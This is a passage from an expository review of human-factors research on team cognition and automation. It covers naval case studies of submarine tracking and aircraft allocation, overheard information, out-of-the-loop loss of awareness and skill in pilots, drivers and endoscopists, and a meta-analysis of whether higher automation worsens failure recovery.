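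It is also unclear whether shared models or transactive memory matter more. Transactive memory had the higher estimate in 2010, at 0.44 against 0.32 for shared models, but the lower one in the 2017 update, at 0.29 against 0.39. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues suggest that teams have become more specialised and scattered, and so depend more on a common view of the task. However, the update included the older studies, so the newer studies must have differed from them by more than the combined estimates show. If the older results carried over unchanged, the added studies averaged only about 0.17 for transactive memory before correction, compared with 0.37 in the original set. A drop of that size could also come from changes in how researchers measured transactive memory.

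Most of this evidence is correlational, and success may itself make team members' views more alike or lead them to rate their coordination highly. Training experiments help a little in separating cause from effect. Richard Moreland and colleagues found that teams whose members had trained together outperformed teams whose members had trained separately, and attributed the difference to transactive memory. But people who train together also practise interacting, so the result also fits Cooke and colleagues' account.

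The averages may also overstate the benefit of shared models for crews that supervise machines. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found that the correlation with performance was only 0.25 in action teams, which coordinate physical tasks under time pressure, compared with 0.40 in decision-making teams and 0.52 in project teams. They had expected shared models to matter most in action teams, and the result fits poorly with a theory that began with expert crews coordinating without speaking. Niler and colleagues suggest that other arrangements can substitute for shared cognition. They found a weaker link between shared cognition and performance in teams with clear lines of authority, where members already know who will decide.

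## Two naval studies of automation in a team

Engineers who replace part of a team with a machine need to find out what the members know and how they pass it on. In *Human centric systems engineering*, a doctoral thesis for the University of Bath, Thoms (2009) proposed a way to draw both in one diagram before the machine is installed. Thoms, who worked for the defence company BAE Systems while writing the thesis, tried the method on two jobs aboard Royal Navy ships: tracking submarines and assigning aircraft to meet an air attack.

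Thoms complained that earlier methods mostly described one person doing a fixed task. One group of researchers had recognised air defence as a job for a team but analysed only one role in it. Such an analysis may show how a new display affects its user, but not how it affects a colleague who used to get information from that user.

### Drawing how a team thinks

Thoms used three abilities to describe what people contribute to military planning. Awareness is perceiving the current situation in light of one's goals. Understanding is seeing how the situation could develop and what one could do about it. Deliberation is choosing between the possibilities, including working out which decisions to make now.

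Suppose an officer hears that a submarine is nearby and getting closer. This is awareness. The officer understands that the submarine may be preparing to attack or only passing, and that the ship could turn away, keep listening or attack first. Choosing among these actions is deliberation. Endsley's levels of situation awareness do not include this choice. Thoms includes it because a coming decision affects what a person looks for. For example, an officer who is deciding whether to turn away will want to know the submarine's course before its type.

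The engineer draws one such diagram for each role, with arrows for incoming and outgoing information, and then connects the roles. If one officer needs to know a submarine's probable intent but no diagram shows anyone supplying it, either the engineer has missed something or nobody on the team has that job.

When an arrow in a diagram links one person to another, the second may still not understand the first. In Thoms's planning example, a commander and a planning officer start with the same briefing, but their views of the situation diverge once the operation begins. The commander follows events from moment to moment, while the planning officer looks further ahead and relies on reports that arrive late. A new plan should therefore include the planning officer's view of the situation, so that the commander can see whether the plan still fits.

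Each of one person's three abilities can influence each of another's, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 possible paths of influence between two people. A team of three has 3 pairs and 27 paths, and a team of seven has 21 pairs and 189 paths. Most of these paths will have little effect, and the engineer has to judge which ones matter.

The full process has five steps:

1. State what the system is for, who works in it, what each person is responsible for and what limits the design.
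2. Draw the work as a simple sequence, add the ways in which events feed back into it, and mark where awareness, understanding and deliberation occur.
3. Draw each person's role, check it with someone who has done the job, and join the roles into a team model.
4. Decide what counts as good performance, including the part that people play in it.
5. Put the proposed machine into the team model, look for information or knowledge that people would lose, and change the design to supply it.

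### From seven people to three

The first study compares submarine tracking on two classes of warship. On the older Type 42 destroyers, seven people did the work. Three sonar operators interpreted the sounds and the sonar screens, and two sonar controllers adjusted the equipment to suit the water. A chief petty officer planned and oversaw the search, and an anti-submarine warfare officer was responsible for defending the ship.

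Before a shift, the chief told the operators which submarines might be in the area, how they had recently behaved, what was on the seabed and where friendly forces would be. For instance, an operator who knew that a helicopter would lower a sonar into the water would recognise the sound.

The team recorded its contacts by hand on a "bird table", which showed where each submarine was and what it had been doing. When the chief and the operators updated it, they tended to discuss what a submarine was up to and where it might go next. One might suggest an explanation, and another might give a reason to doubt it. The officer in charge could overhear this, and so learned what the team believed and why.

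That mattered because a submarine may turn either to avoid an underwater ridge or to hide behind it. The chief and the officer used the sea chart under the plotted track to tell which it was doing. It could even be unclear whether a submarine was there at all, since a group of dolphins following a ship can look like a submarine.

On the Type 23 frigates, three people do the job with more help from software. The sonar picks out objects, and one controller corrects its errors. The ship's combat system filters out stationary objects and joins successive detections of a moving object into a track. An action picture supervisor repairs the tracks that the software fails to join, and these failures can be frequent in poor conditions. An anti-submarine warfare director uses the resulting picture to decide what to do.

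| | Type 42 destroyer | Type 23 frigate |
|---|---|---|
| Who interprets the sonar first | Three operators | Software, with one controller |
| Where the team records contacts | On a hand-kept table | On an electronic picture |
| Where longer-term behaviour is kept | On the table and in discussion | In the supervisor's and director's heads |
| How the person in charge learns the reasons | By overhearing and discussion | By talking to the supervisor |

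The supervisor cannot see the sonar without walking over to it. The controller can describe an underwater feature aloud, but the electronic picture cannot show it. The supervisor could type in a guess about what a submarine intends, but is usually too busy repairing tracks. So although the frigate has far more computing power, its crew has to remember things that the destroyer's crew could read off a table. Hutchins's point about the cockpit applies here, because a test of what the crew knew about submarines would not reveal the change.

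### Gains, losses and the lost submarine

The new arrangement needs fewer people, and an alarm sounds when there is a contact, so nobody has to watch an empty screen for hours. That is a substantial improvement, because people are poor at keeping watch for rare signals.

Thoms also reports several losses from automation, based on a military specialist's observations. An experienced operator could hear the pitch of a submarine's propeller change as it slowed. The software did not register this change and took longer to turn the sound into a new track. Three operators also brought different experience to the same sound, which made it more likely that one would recognise something unusual, though the chief's briefing could have reduced this advantage by giving all three the same expectations.

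The alarm also has a drawback. The destroyer's operators had been listening all along, but someone on the frigate may have been dealing with other equipment and must work out the underwater situation after the alarm sounds. If aircraft are attacking at the same time, the director deals with them first because they leave less time to respond. When the director returns to the submarine, the screen shows only its last few positions and a straight line projected from them.

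A display that shows only a submarine's recent positions makes it hard to tell what the submarine intends. If a submarine has followed the ship at the same distance for an hour, it hardly moves on a display centred on the ship. A fixed map showing both vessels' positions over that hour makes the pursuit obvious, because the submarine's track follows the ship's. Thoms recommended such a map and noted that the system probably already stored the older positions.

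The simplest recommendation was to bring back the "furthest-on circle", which the destroyer's crew drew on the table when they lost a contact. The centre is the submarine's last known position, and the radius is the greatest distance it could have travelled since:

radius = top speed × time since the last contact

If its top speed is 20 knots (nautical miles an hour), it can be up to 10 nautical miles away after 30 minutes. Doubling the time doubles the radius of the circle it could be in, which quadruples the circle's area.

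| Time since contact | Radius (nautical miles) | Area (square nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 5 | 79 |
| 30 minutes | 10 | 314 |
| 1 hour | 20 | 1,257 |
| 2 hours | 40 | 5,027 |

The circle also helps the crew identify new contacts. A contact that appears 8 miles from the submarine's last position after 30 minutes could be the same submarine, because it would have needed to average only 16 knots. A contact 15 miles away would have needed to average 30 knots, so it must be a different vessel, unless the crew has the submarine's top speed wrong.

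After two hours the circle is too large to guide a search, but it still reminds everyone that a submarine is out there. Thoms criticised tracking systems for no longer showing this once they lose the signal. When a reviewer called the proposed changes obvious, Thoms asked why nobody had made them when the automation was installed.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

The main expert for this study was Thoms's father, a retired Royal Navy torpedo and anti-submarine instructor who knew the earlier tracking systems. His experience makes him a good source on how the older crews worked, but he was describing a way of working he had been part of, and the study had no second veteran to correct his memory.

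The thesis presents the problems on the frigates as something the framework could have predicted. But Thoms already knew the system and how effective it was from earlier work for the Ministry of Defence, so this was not a blind test. The claim would be more convincing if engineers who did not know about the problems had found them using the framework.

Thoms also gave no figures for how many submarines each crew found, lost or misidentified, and kept the discussion of effectiveness general because the details could be sensitive. Even with such figures, the comparison would be hard to interpret, because the ships differed in equipment, crew size and purpose (the Type 42 was mainly an anti-aircraft ship). For example, the smaller crew alone could explain the loss of varied viewpoints, and a navy could restore some of those viewpoints by adding an operator without changing the software.

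A simulator would allow a fairer test. *Increased Information Integration in Future Undersea Command and Control* (Michailovs, 2019) describes a simulated submarine control room with two sonar operators, an operator for the optical sensors, two people who estimate the movements of contacts and a manager who checks the results. One version reproduces the separate systems of present control rooms, so that experimenters can study the effect of displays that combine more information. To address Thoms's question, experimenters could try large and small crews with both old and new equipment, and measure how soon each crew noticed a submarine slowing down. They could also ask the person in charge why the team believed what it did.

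### Plans that people would not have made

The second study concerns a machine that the navy had not yet installed. Fighter aircraft patrol around a group of ships to protect them from air attack. In the existing system, each ship defends one sector with the aircraft assigned to it. Attackers usually come from one direction, so one ship's few aircraft may be overwhelmed while the other ships' aircraft have nothing to do.

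An algorithm from Imperial College could assign all the aircraft together. Its inputs are the position, speed and direction of every aircraft on both sides, and the defenders' remaining missiles and flying time. Officers rank the attackers by priority and say what the plan should achieve, such as finishing quickly or saving missiles. The output lists which aircraft should meet which attacker, where and when, and the probability of success.

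The best plan can look wrong. Suppose two defending aircraft face a bomber and a fighter, and have these chances of destroying them:

| | Against the bomber | Against the fighter |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Aircraft 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Aircraft 1 is closer to the bomber and more likely to destroy it than aircraft 2, so a person might well send aircraft 1 to the bomber and aircraft 2 to the fighter. The pair would then destroy 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 attackers on average. If they swap targets, the average rises to 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5, but the pilot of aircraft 1 has to fly past the bomber to reach the fighter. Thoms notes that pilots naturally tend to engage any enemy within range. With more aircraft, a plan may give some of them several targets and others none.

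Seven roles shared the existing job. The anti-air warfare commander planned the defence, and the commanding officer approved the plan. The principal warfare officer watched for attackers that the ship's own weapons would have to stop. An anti-air warfare officer divided the aircraft among fighter controllers, who gave the pilots their tasks. An air co-ordinator and a force marshal managed aircraft joining, leaving or outside the fight.

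The team's plan existed only in these people's heads. They needed time to discuss it, and they tended to choose simple tactics that everyone could follow but that an enemy could also anticipate. Showing the plan on a screen could help with both problems if the team understood it.

### Tactical knowledge in a table

The chances of success in the example are a form of tactical knowledge. In the existing team, the senior officers learn from training and experience how one type of aircraft is likely to fare against another. For the algorithm, this knowledge must be written as numbers in a table. Thoms warned that officers who rely on the table may stop learning what it contains, or lose the ability to apply it.

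This could leave nobody able to tell when the table is out of date. Suppose the enemy changes tactics, and the chance of aircraft 2 destroying the bomber falls from 0.7 to 0.2. The swap is now worth 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0, less than the 1.1 from the obvious plan. If nobody updates the table, the algorithm will still recommend the swap and predict 1.5. An officer would have to know something about the tactics to notice the mistake, because the algorithm's arithmetic is still correct.

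Thoms therefore wanted officers to review the numbers regularly and revise them after each engagement, which would also give them a reason to maintain the knowledge. This is more demanding than approving a finished plan, because officers have to compare what they expected with what happened.

The rest of the solution was a "wrapper", software around the algorithm that would leave the calculation unchanged. Officers could play a plan forward to see where the aircraft would go, how likely the plan was to work and what forces would be left. During the fight, the wrapper would show the plan over the live picture and help officers recognise when they needed a new plan. Afterwards, it would replay the engagement so that the team could discuss it and correct the table.

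Officers would use the same plan for different purposes. The commanding officer needs to know what forces will remain for a second attack, while the principal warfare officer needs to know when the ship can fire without endangering its own aircraft. Thoms wanted one person to run the algorithm, because if several officers each ran it on their own version of the problem, they would soon be working from different plans.

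Thoms also warned about complacency, writing that people tend to "let the machine get on with it" once they know it can do a job. The algorithm cannot recognise when the wider situation has changed, so someone has to keep checking that it is solving the right problem. This concern was a reason for the design, but the study did not measure how closely anyone checked the machine.

### Who should have the tool

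A human-factors team at BAE Systems, led by Ian MacLeod, studied the same algorithm at about the same time. The combat system engineers had intended it for the fighter controllers. MacLeod's team accepted this and interviewed two controllers. Thoms's team model showed that controllers carry out plans but do not make them. It suggested that the algorithm better suited the anti-air warfare commander, two levels higher, who was responsible for planning and already had most of the necessary information.

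MacLeod's team recommended a prototype that would show only the first two stages of a plan at a time. This would simplify the display, but Thoms objected that it would hide the later consequences, which a commander has to weigh. Two stages might be enough for a controller who only needs to send a pilot to the next target. MacLeod's team and Thoms disagreed largely because they had different views of who would use the display.

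The comparison favours Thoms's method, which took 15 working days against 40 for the other study. However, Thoms did one of the two studies, chose the points of comparison and judged the result. The two teams were also not fully independent, since MacLeod's team added a recommendation after a review with Thoms. The clearest evidence of the method's value is that the project dropped its plan to give the tool to the controllers. The thesis is inconsistent about who should get it instead. In the analysis it is the anti-air warfare commander, but in later passages it is the anti-air warfare officer, which is a different role.

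Nobody had built the wrapper or tried it with a crew, and Thoms acknowledged that its effectiveness was a matter of conjecture. The only available person who had held one of the roles was a retired anti-air warfare officer, and experts had only a couple of days for the study over a year. An independent review concluded that the design would probably work better than the one then under development. That conclusion is a reasonable basis for building a prototype, but it doesn't show whether officers would understand the plans in time or keep the table up to date.

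### What people learn by overhearing

Thoms's final method leaves out overheard discussions like the one at the bird table in the first study. In a footnote, Thoms calls them "leaks" and excludes them because they depend so heavily on circumstances. An engineer who followed the method could diagram every official report from the chief to the officer, replace each with an electronic message and find nothing missing, even though the officer would have lost the reasoning behind the reports.

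Aviation researchers have studied a similar loss more directly. Pilots on a shared radio frequency hear the controller's instructions to other aircraft as well as their own. From this "party line" they may learn that an aircraft ahead has met bad weather or is circling, waiting to land. A data link sends a text message to only one aircraft, so the others hear nothing. Midkiff and Hansman (1992), in *Identification of Important "Party Line" Information Elements*, set out to identify which of this information pilots would most need replaced.

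Pilots think the loss would matter. *'Party line' information use studies and implications for ATC datalink communications* reports that they consistently rated overheard information as important, and some items as critical. It seemed to matter most on or near the airport. But pilots may rate information highly even if it seldom changes what they do. Designers may also be able to supply some of the overheard information another way, such as by showing nearby traffic on a display.

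Overhearing can also do harm. In *Flight Deck Party Line/Situational Awareness*, Neumeier, Mitman and colleagues examined incident reports in which the party line had contributed to an error. In some cases the overheard information was wrong. In others the crew acted wrongly on what they heard, and almost half of those errors came from crews who followed an instruction meant for an aircraft with a similar call sign. Sending a message to only one aircraft should prevent most of these mistakes. The reports cannot show whether the party line does more good than harm, because pilots have little reason to report the many times overhearing helped them.

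Paper flight strips raise the same question for air traffic controllers. Each strip carries the details of one flight, and a colleague in the next seat can see a controller pick one up, move it or write on it. An electronic strip can hold the same details, but the colleague loses this cue unless the change also appears on a screen they can see.

Overheard information is probably harder to replace in the naval case than on the pilots' radio. Pilots mostly overhear facts, such as where another aircraft is going, and a display can show these to everyone. The officer on the destroyer overheard people disagreeing about what a sound meant. A frigate's screen could show the team's conclusion, and even how confident they were, but because only one person interprets the sonar, there may be no disagreement to overhear.

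## Loss of awareness and skill when a machine does the task

On the Type 23 frigate, an officer who answered a sonar alarm had to work out a situation that the destroyer's operators would have been following all along. This is an example of the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who no longer take an active part in a task are slower or worse at taking it back. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* divides the problem into a loss of situation awareness, where operators may not know the present state of the system, and a loss of manual skills, where they may no longer be able to do the task as well as they once could.

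An operator can lose either awareness or skill without losing the other. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 over the Pacific with an engine that was gradually losing power. The autopilot compensated, so the pilot did not notice until it stopped compensating and the aircraft fell thousands of feet. The crew still had the skill to recover the aircraft, but they had not known the state of the engine. A pilot who had lost skill but not awareness would see at once that the autopilot had disconnected, but would then land badly for lack of practice.

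"Loop" has more than one meaning. *Humanwashing* (2026) distinguishes a control loop, in which a person acts on the system, from an information loop, which keeps the person aware of it. In a scheme by Merat and colleagues, described in *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022), a driver who steers and watches the road is in the loop, one who only watches is "on the loop", and one who does neither is out of it. An attentive supervisor is never out of the loop under this scheme, but the best-known experiment on the out-of-the-loop problem suggests that attentive supervisors can still lose understanding.

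### The navigation experiment

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published an experiment in 1995 that compared five levels of control over navigation decisions. Participants either decided without help or used an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend or make a choice. Depending on the level, the system only recommended a choice, acted with the participant's approval, acted unless the participant vetoed it, or acted without consent.

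The expert system then failed, and participants had to decide for themselves. Endsley and Kiris timed those decisions and tested awareness with SAGAT, in which the simulation freezes while participants answer questions. Low awareness was associated with slow decisions after the failure. Willems and Heiney (2002) report in *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment* that people who had worked at lower levels of automation kept better awareness and were better able to do the task by hand.

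Automation harmed only one kind of awareness, participants' understanding of what the basic facts meant. They still perceived the facts themselves. Endsley and Kiris considered three possible causes: reduced vigilance (including complacency), a shift from active to passive information processing, and a change in the feedback the operator receives. Reduced vigilance was an unlikely cause because people who had stopped paying attention should have missed facts as well. Changed feedback was also unlikely because choosing a route on a computer involves no engine noise or vibration that automation could take away. That left passive processing. Someone who has to choose a route must work out what the facts imply, while someone watching a machine choose can take in the same facts without doing so.

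This is an argument by elimination, so its strength depends on the evidence against the other two causes. A test may miss a small loss of perception, particularly if its questions about basic facts are easy. Participants who had been deciding for themselves also had more recent practice, which could have made them faster after the failure regardless of what they knew about the situation.

### Telling the three causes apart

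Each cause predicts a different remedy, which gives researchers a way to test them.

| Cause | What goes wrong | What should restore awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced vigilance | The operator misses more as the watch goes on | A break |
| Passive processing | The operator sees facts without working out what they mean | Having to make decisions, with the same display |
| Changed feedback | The machine removes a cue that the operator used | Putting the cue back, even if the operator only watches |

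The third cause matters most where automation also moves people away from the equipment. *What factors may influence decision-making* (2022), a review about crewless ships, notes that pilots who fly aircraft remotely find faults harder to diagnose because they no longer feel changes in altitude or engine vibration.

An experiment could vary all three at once, with a short or long watch, an operator who decides or only observes, and a cue that is present or absent. This makes eight conditions. The people who only observe should see a replay of other participants' decisions, so that both groups face the same events. Better or worse choices by the machine could then not explain a difference between the groups.

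Existing studies fall short of this. Willems and Heiney had 16 air traffic controllers work in both positions of a two-person team. The radar controller directs the aircraft, and the data controller plans ahead and assists. The controllers had better awareness in the radar position, which fits the idea that acting helps understanding, but the two positions also involve looking at different things. With more automation, the data controller looked less at the radar and more at the new decision tool, and gave the radar controller less help under heavy traffic.

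*Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness*, a thesis from Texas Tech University, gave each of 72 people one of four collision-detection systems. When the system was unreliable, people whose system did more than gather information took longer to spot a coming collision. Lower awareness of altitude and destination statistically accounted for the delay. The thesis measured awareness by how much people monitored these details, so the result is evidence of reduced attention at least as much as of passive processing.

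The causes may also be hard to separate in principle. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews evidence connecting the problem with mind wandering. An operator whose mind has wandered might still read a gauge without considering what the number means. A freeze test would then show good perception and poor comprehension, the pattern that Endsley and Kiris took as evidence against a lapse of vigilance. Eye tracking could help separate the causes, since *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* reports that disengaging from a task and becoming less vigilant affect eye movements differently.

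### Which part of the task to automate

If passive processing is the main cause, designers should leave people some of the thinking. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) is the full report of an experiment that tested which part. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes moving towards the centre of a screen. There were too many boxes to catch them all, so the students needed a strategy. The experimenters split the task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, and divided these functions between person and computer in ten ways.

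Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, to simulate automation failures, control passed to the student at three random moments for a minute each. The other two trials contained freezes to test awareness. Three of the ten arrangements show the main results.

| | Action support | Batch processing | Automated decision making |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who generates options | Person | Person | Both |
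| Who selects | Person | Person | Computer |
| Who carries out | Both | Computer | Computer |
| Boxes handled in normal running | Most | Most | Fewer |
| Recovery after a failure | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Comprehension | Lower | Lower | Higher |

Help with carrying out the task improved normal performance the most, but people recovered better from failures if they still did part of that work themselves. In batch processing, the student lined up a queue of boxes and the computer worked through it. Kaber and Endsley think that planning the queue kept students focused on future boxes, so they did not notice that the computer had stopped. Action support improved normal performance without the same harm to recovery.

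Fewer boxes were handled when the person and computer both generated options than when only one of them did. Having the computer select an option made little difference to performance, but it lowered workload and improved awareness.

The last result seems to contradict the navigation experiment, in which handing decisions to a machine reduced understanding. Kaber and Endsley argue that the students were overloaded, and that having fewer jobs gave them more time to look at the screen. Letting a machine make the choices may therefore free up people's attention in a hectic task but remove their reason to think in a slow one. Supervising reliable equipment is usually closer to the slow task.

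With automated decision making, the students had higher comprehension but recovered poorly from failures, so an awareness score alone would have overstated how ready they were to take over. However, the evidence for any single arrangement is thin, because the 60 trials with failures, if spread evenly, give only six for each of the ten arrangements. The students also had to take over three times in ten minutes, far more often than a pilot or plant operator would.

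### Taking back control of a car

Resuming a task involves noticing that something has changed, looking at the situation, understanding it and acting. These steps can happen out of order. A driver may grab the wheel as soon as an alarm sounds and only then find out why it went off.

Schwarz, Brown and colleagues, in *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, timed several of the steps with 20 drivers in a moving simulator at the University of Iowa. The drivers answered trivia questions on a tablet while the car drove itself. The car signaled them to take over five or ten seconds before an obstacle such as a work zone. The table combines their results with those of earlier studies they cite.

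| What researchers timed | Result |
|---|---|
| Response to an urgent request on a test track | 2.1 to 2.3 seconds |
| Response to a request in four stages on a test track | 17 seconds |
| Response to a request in the Iowa simulator | 4.1 seconds |
| Return to a normal gaze in the Iowa simulator | Often more than 20 seconds |
| Return to normal steering in the Iowa simulator | Up to 30 seconds |
| Regaining control, then fully stabilising the car, in an earlier study | About 15 seconds, then up to 40 |

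The response times partly reflect how urgent the request seemed. The Iowa drivers had 30 seconds' notice before a motorway exit, with a more urgent message every ten seconds. The largest group waited for the third message and responded about two seconds after it.

Schwarz and colleagues conclude that for 15 to 25 seconds after taking the controls, a driver may be vulnerable to missing a hazard. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 110 metres in the 4 seconds before the driver takes over and about 560 metres in 20 seconds. But the figure for gaze is probably too high because of how they calculated it. They averaged the share of time spent looking at the road over a moving window of 17 seconds, and counted gaze as normal once the share reached 70 percent. Suppose a driver looks at the road 10 percent of the time before taking over and 80 percent from that moment on. If the window covers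 the previous 17 seconds, the average reaches 70 percent after *t* seconds, where

0.8*t* + 0.1(17 − *t*) = 0.7 × 17

which gives *t* ≈ 15. A driver who looked up immediately would thus appear to need 15 seconds. The steering figure has a different weakness, because drivers were passing the work zone or other obstacle during the same half minute, and some of the uneven steering may have been a response to the road.

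A driver who has touched the controls may not yet be ready to drive. In another study that Schwarz and colleagues cite, drivers could take over within a couple of seconds whether they had five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. With five seconds, they braked more and had less time to check their blind spots. None of the times in the table directly measures understanding. Schwarz and colleagues did not try to measure situation awareness, and treated the time drivers took to look back at the road as the minimum needed to regain it.

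All these drivers also had a warning, so they did not have to notice for themselves that they needed to take over. A takeover time of four seconds means little for a driver who has not noticed this. *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (de Winter, Stanton and colleagues, 2016) found that people reacted quickly to obvious events, such as a pedestrian crossing, but often failed to react when the automation failed while the car was moving slowly.

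### What pilots forget

Evidence on how people lose a skill they have practised for years comes mainly from airline pilots, because laboratory experiments with students and half-hour driving simulations are too short to show it. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 pilots fly routine and non-routine scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew with the automation on, by hand, and by hand without the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. The researchers counted the tasks in which a pilot strayed significantly from the right speed, altitude or course, and asked the pilots what they had been thinking about.

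The Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety organisation, reported that pilots remained good at scanning the instruments and handling the controls, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots who let their thoughts wander while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

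Bainbridge expected physical skill to fade in people who only watch a machine, but Casner's results suggest that her predictions about knowledge were more accurate. Similarly, according to slides from NASA, well-learned hand-eye skills last without regular practice, but people need practice to recall procedures and reason through problems.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills* tested each pilot only after years of automated flying. Without earlier scores for the same pilots, nobody can tell how much skill they lost, and some of the weakness may be in skills they never had. According to the NASA slides, airlines practise each abnormal event with a single example, so pilots may learn that example without learning to handle a different one. The link between wandering thoughts and poorer navigation is also only a correlation. Pilots who are less interested in navigation might both think about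 other things and do worse at it.

*Flying the Needles* (2016), a larger study, found that handling skills do fade. It had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand, using basic instruments, and compared captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the correct path, and recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. Both studies can be right, because Casner's team counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, whereas *Flying the Needles* measured any deviation. A pilot could become less precise and still stay within safe limits. Automation may not be the only reason long-haul pilots were less precise, since they make only a few flights a month and would have little practice at landing even in an older aircraft.

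### Endoscopists after routine use of AI

The most discussed recent evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that at the end of 2021 began using software to detect polyps in the bowel. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether a doctor used the software. The researchers compared examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

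Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 percent). The difference is 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

However, other changes at the centres might explain the drop in detection. The total number of examinations, including the 734 with the software, rose from 795 to 1,382 in the same length of time, and busier doctors may examine each patient less thoroughly. Detection with the software was 25.3 percent, also below the earlier 28.4 percent, although such software usually increases detection. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have become worse at searching, which would have lowered both later figures.

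Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures. The doctors may have come to expect a prompt from the software and searched less actively on days without it. This change of habit would harm patients as much as a loss of skill, but it might disappear within weeks if the software were withdrawn. A better study would also follow similar hospitals without the software over the same months, and check whether detection rates recovered after the doctors who had used the software stopped.

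### Keeping operators engaged

In *Situation Awareness Prompts*, Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022) of Delft University of Technology tried to prevent the loss of awareness by asking supervisors questions about what they were watching. Experimenters use this kind of question to measure awareness, but the Delft team used it to direct attention. Sarter and Woods had warned that SAGAT's questions can alert people to something they would have overlooked, which was the effect the Delft team wanted.

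Eight staff and students, none of them professional controllers, watched a fully automated system direct simulated air traffic. A yes-or-no question appeared about every 100 seconds, and the participants had 30 seconds to answer it using the radar screen. In some runs the questions were about perception and comprehension, such as whether a particular aircraft was a heavy type. In others they were about comprehension and projection, such as whether one aircraft needed to overtake another to avoid a conflict with a third. After 7 or 29 minutes an alarm sounded, the automation stopped and the participants took over.

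Workload jumped when people took over. After the longer watch, the jump was smaller for those who had been answering the harder questions. But the type of question made no significant difference to how far apart people kept the aircraft, how long the collision alert was on or how many commands they gave.

A smaller jump could mean that the harder questions had prepared people for the takeover, or partly that those questions had already raised their workload while they were watching. The experiment had no runs without questions, so it compares two kinds of prompt but doesn't show whether either is better than none. Some participants found the harder questions unclear and guessed. Kim and colleagues considered the tool too distracting for a working control room and suggested using it in training.

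Another approach is to vary how much the machine does. In *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers*, a system estimated controllers' vigilance from their brain activity and adjusted the automation accordingly. Controllers looked at new aircraft sooner with this system than under constant high automation. This result does not show that they understood the traffic better, because looking sooner helps with perception, and in the navigation experiment comprehension was impaired even though perception was intact.

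Neither method gives operators practice at the task itself, and Kim and colleagues suggest this is one reason their participants controlled traffic no better. Casner's team recommended extra practice for pilots, in flight or in a simulator. Some airlines now encourage crews to turn off the autopilot occasionally, according to Inside Science. Flying by hand with the map display on would not be enough practice for the skills that faded most in Casner's study, because the pilot would still not have to work out where the aircraft was.

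## Whether more automation makes failures harder to handle

Practising by hand is one way to keep operators ready for a failure. Another is to automate less of the task, but that helps only if people handle failures worse when the machine does more. Many researchers think they do, and call this the lumberjack effect, because "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall". *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes a trade-off in which a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance and lowers workload while the machine works, but worsens performance when it fails.

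The usual explanation is that when a machine does more of a task, the operator has less to do, loses track of the situation, and therefore handles a failure badly. But having less to do does not always make operators lose track. In Endsley and Kaber's experiment with the coloured boxes, overloaded students understood the situation better when the computer made the choices.

Even if the whole chain holds, it does not follow that designers should automate less. Suppose that a machine fails in a fraction *p* of cases, and that more automation brings a gain *b* in each normal case and an extra loss *c* in each failure. On average, more automation is worth having if

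(1 − *p*)*b* > *pc*

If automation fails in one of every 1,000 cases, less automation is better only if the extra loss that more automation causes in a failure is more than 999 times its gain in a routine case. This could be true in an aircraft, where the gain may be a few minutes of easier work and the loss may be a crash.

### Eighteen experiments

Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey tested the effect in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Within each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation, with manual work as 0. They then ranked the systems again by their results, giving two systems different ranks only if their results differed by a statistically significant amount. They calculated how well the two rankings matched, from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (exactly the same).

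This measure, Kendall's tau, compares pairs of systems. Suppose an experiment has three systems, and people do significantly better with the most automated one than with the other two, which tie. Two of the three pairs then agree with the ranking by degree of automation, and the third is tied. Tau is 2 / √(3 × 2), or about 0.82, because the formula reduces the denominator for the tie.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation | One-sided p-value |
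|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Workload, as rated by operators | 12 | −0.24 | 0.11 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |
| Performance after a failure | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |

The evidence for the benefit is much stronger than the evidence for the cost. The p-values come from tests that looked for an effect only in the predicted direction. Tests that allowed for either direction would double them, and only the result for routine performance would stay below the usual threshold of 0.05. (The meta-analysis gives 0.056 for workload, but the test statistic printed with it corresponds to about 0.11.)

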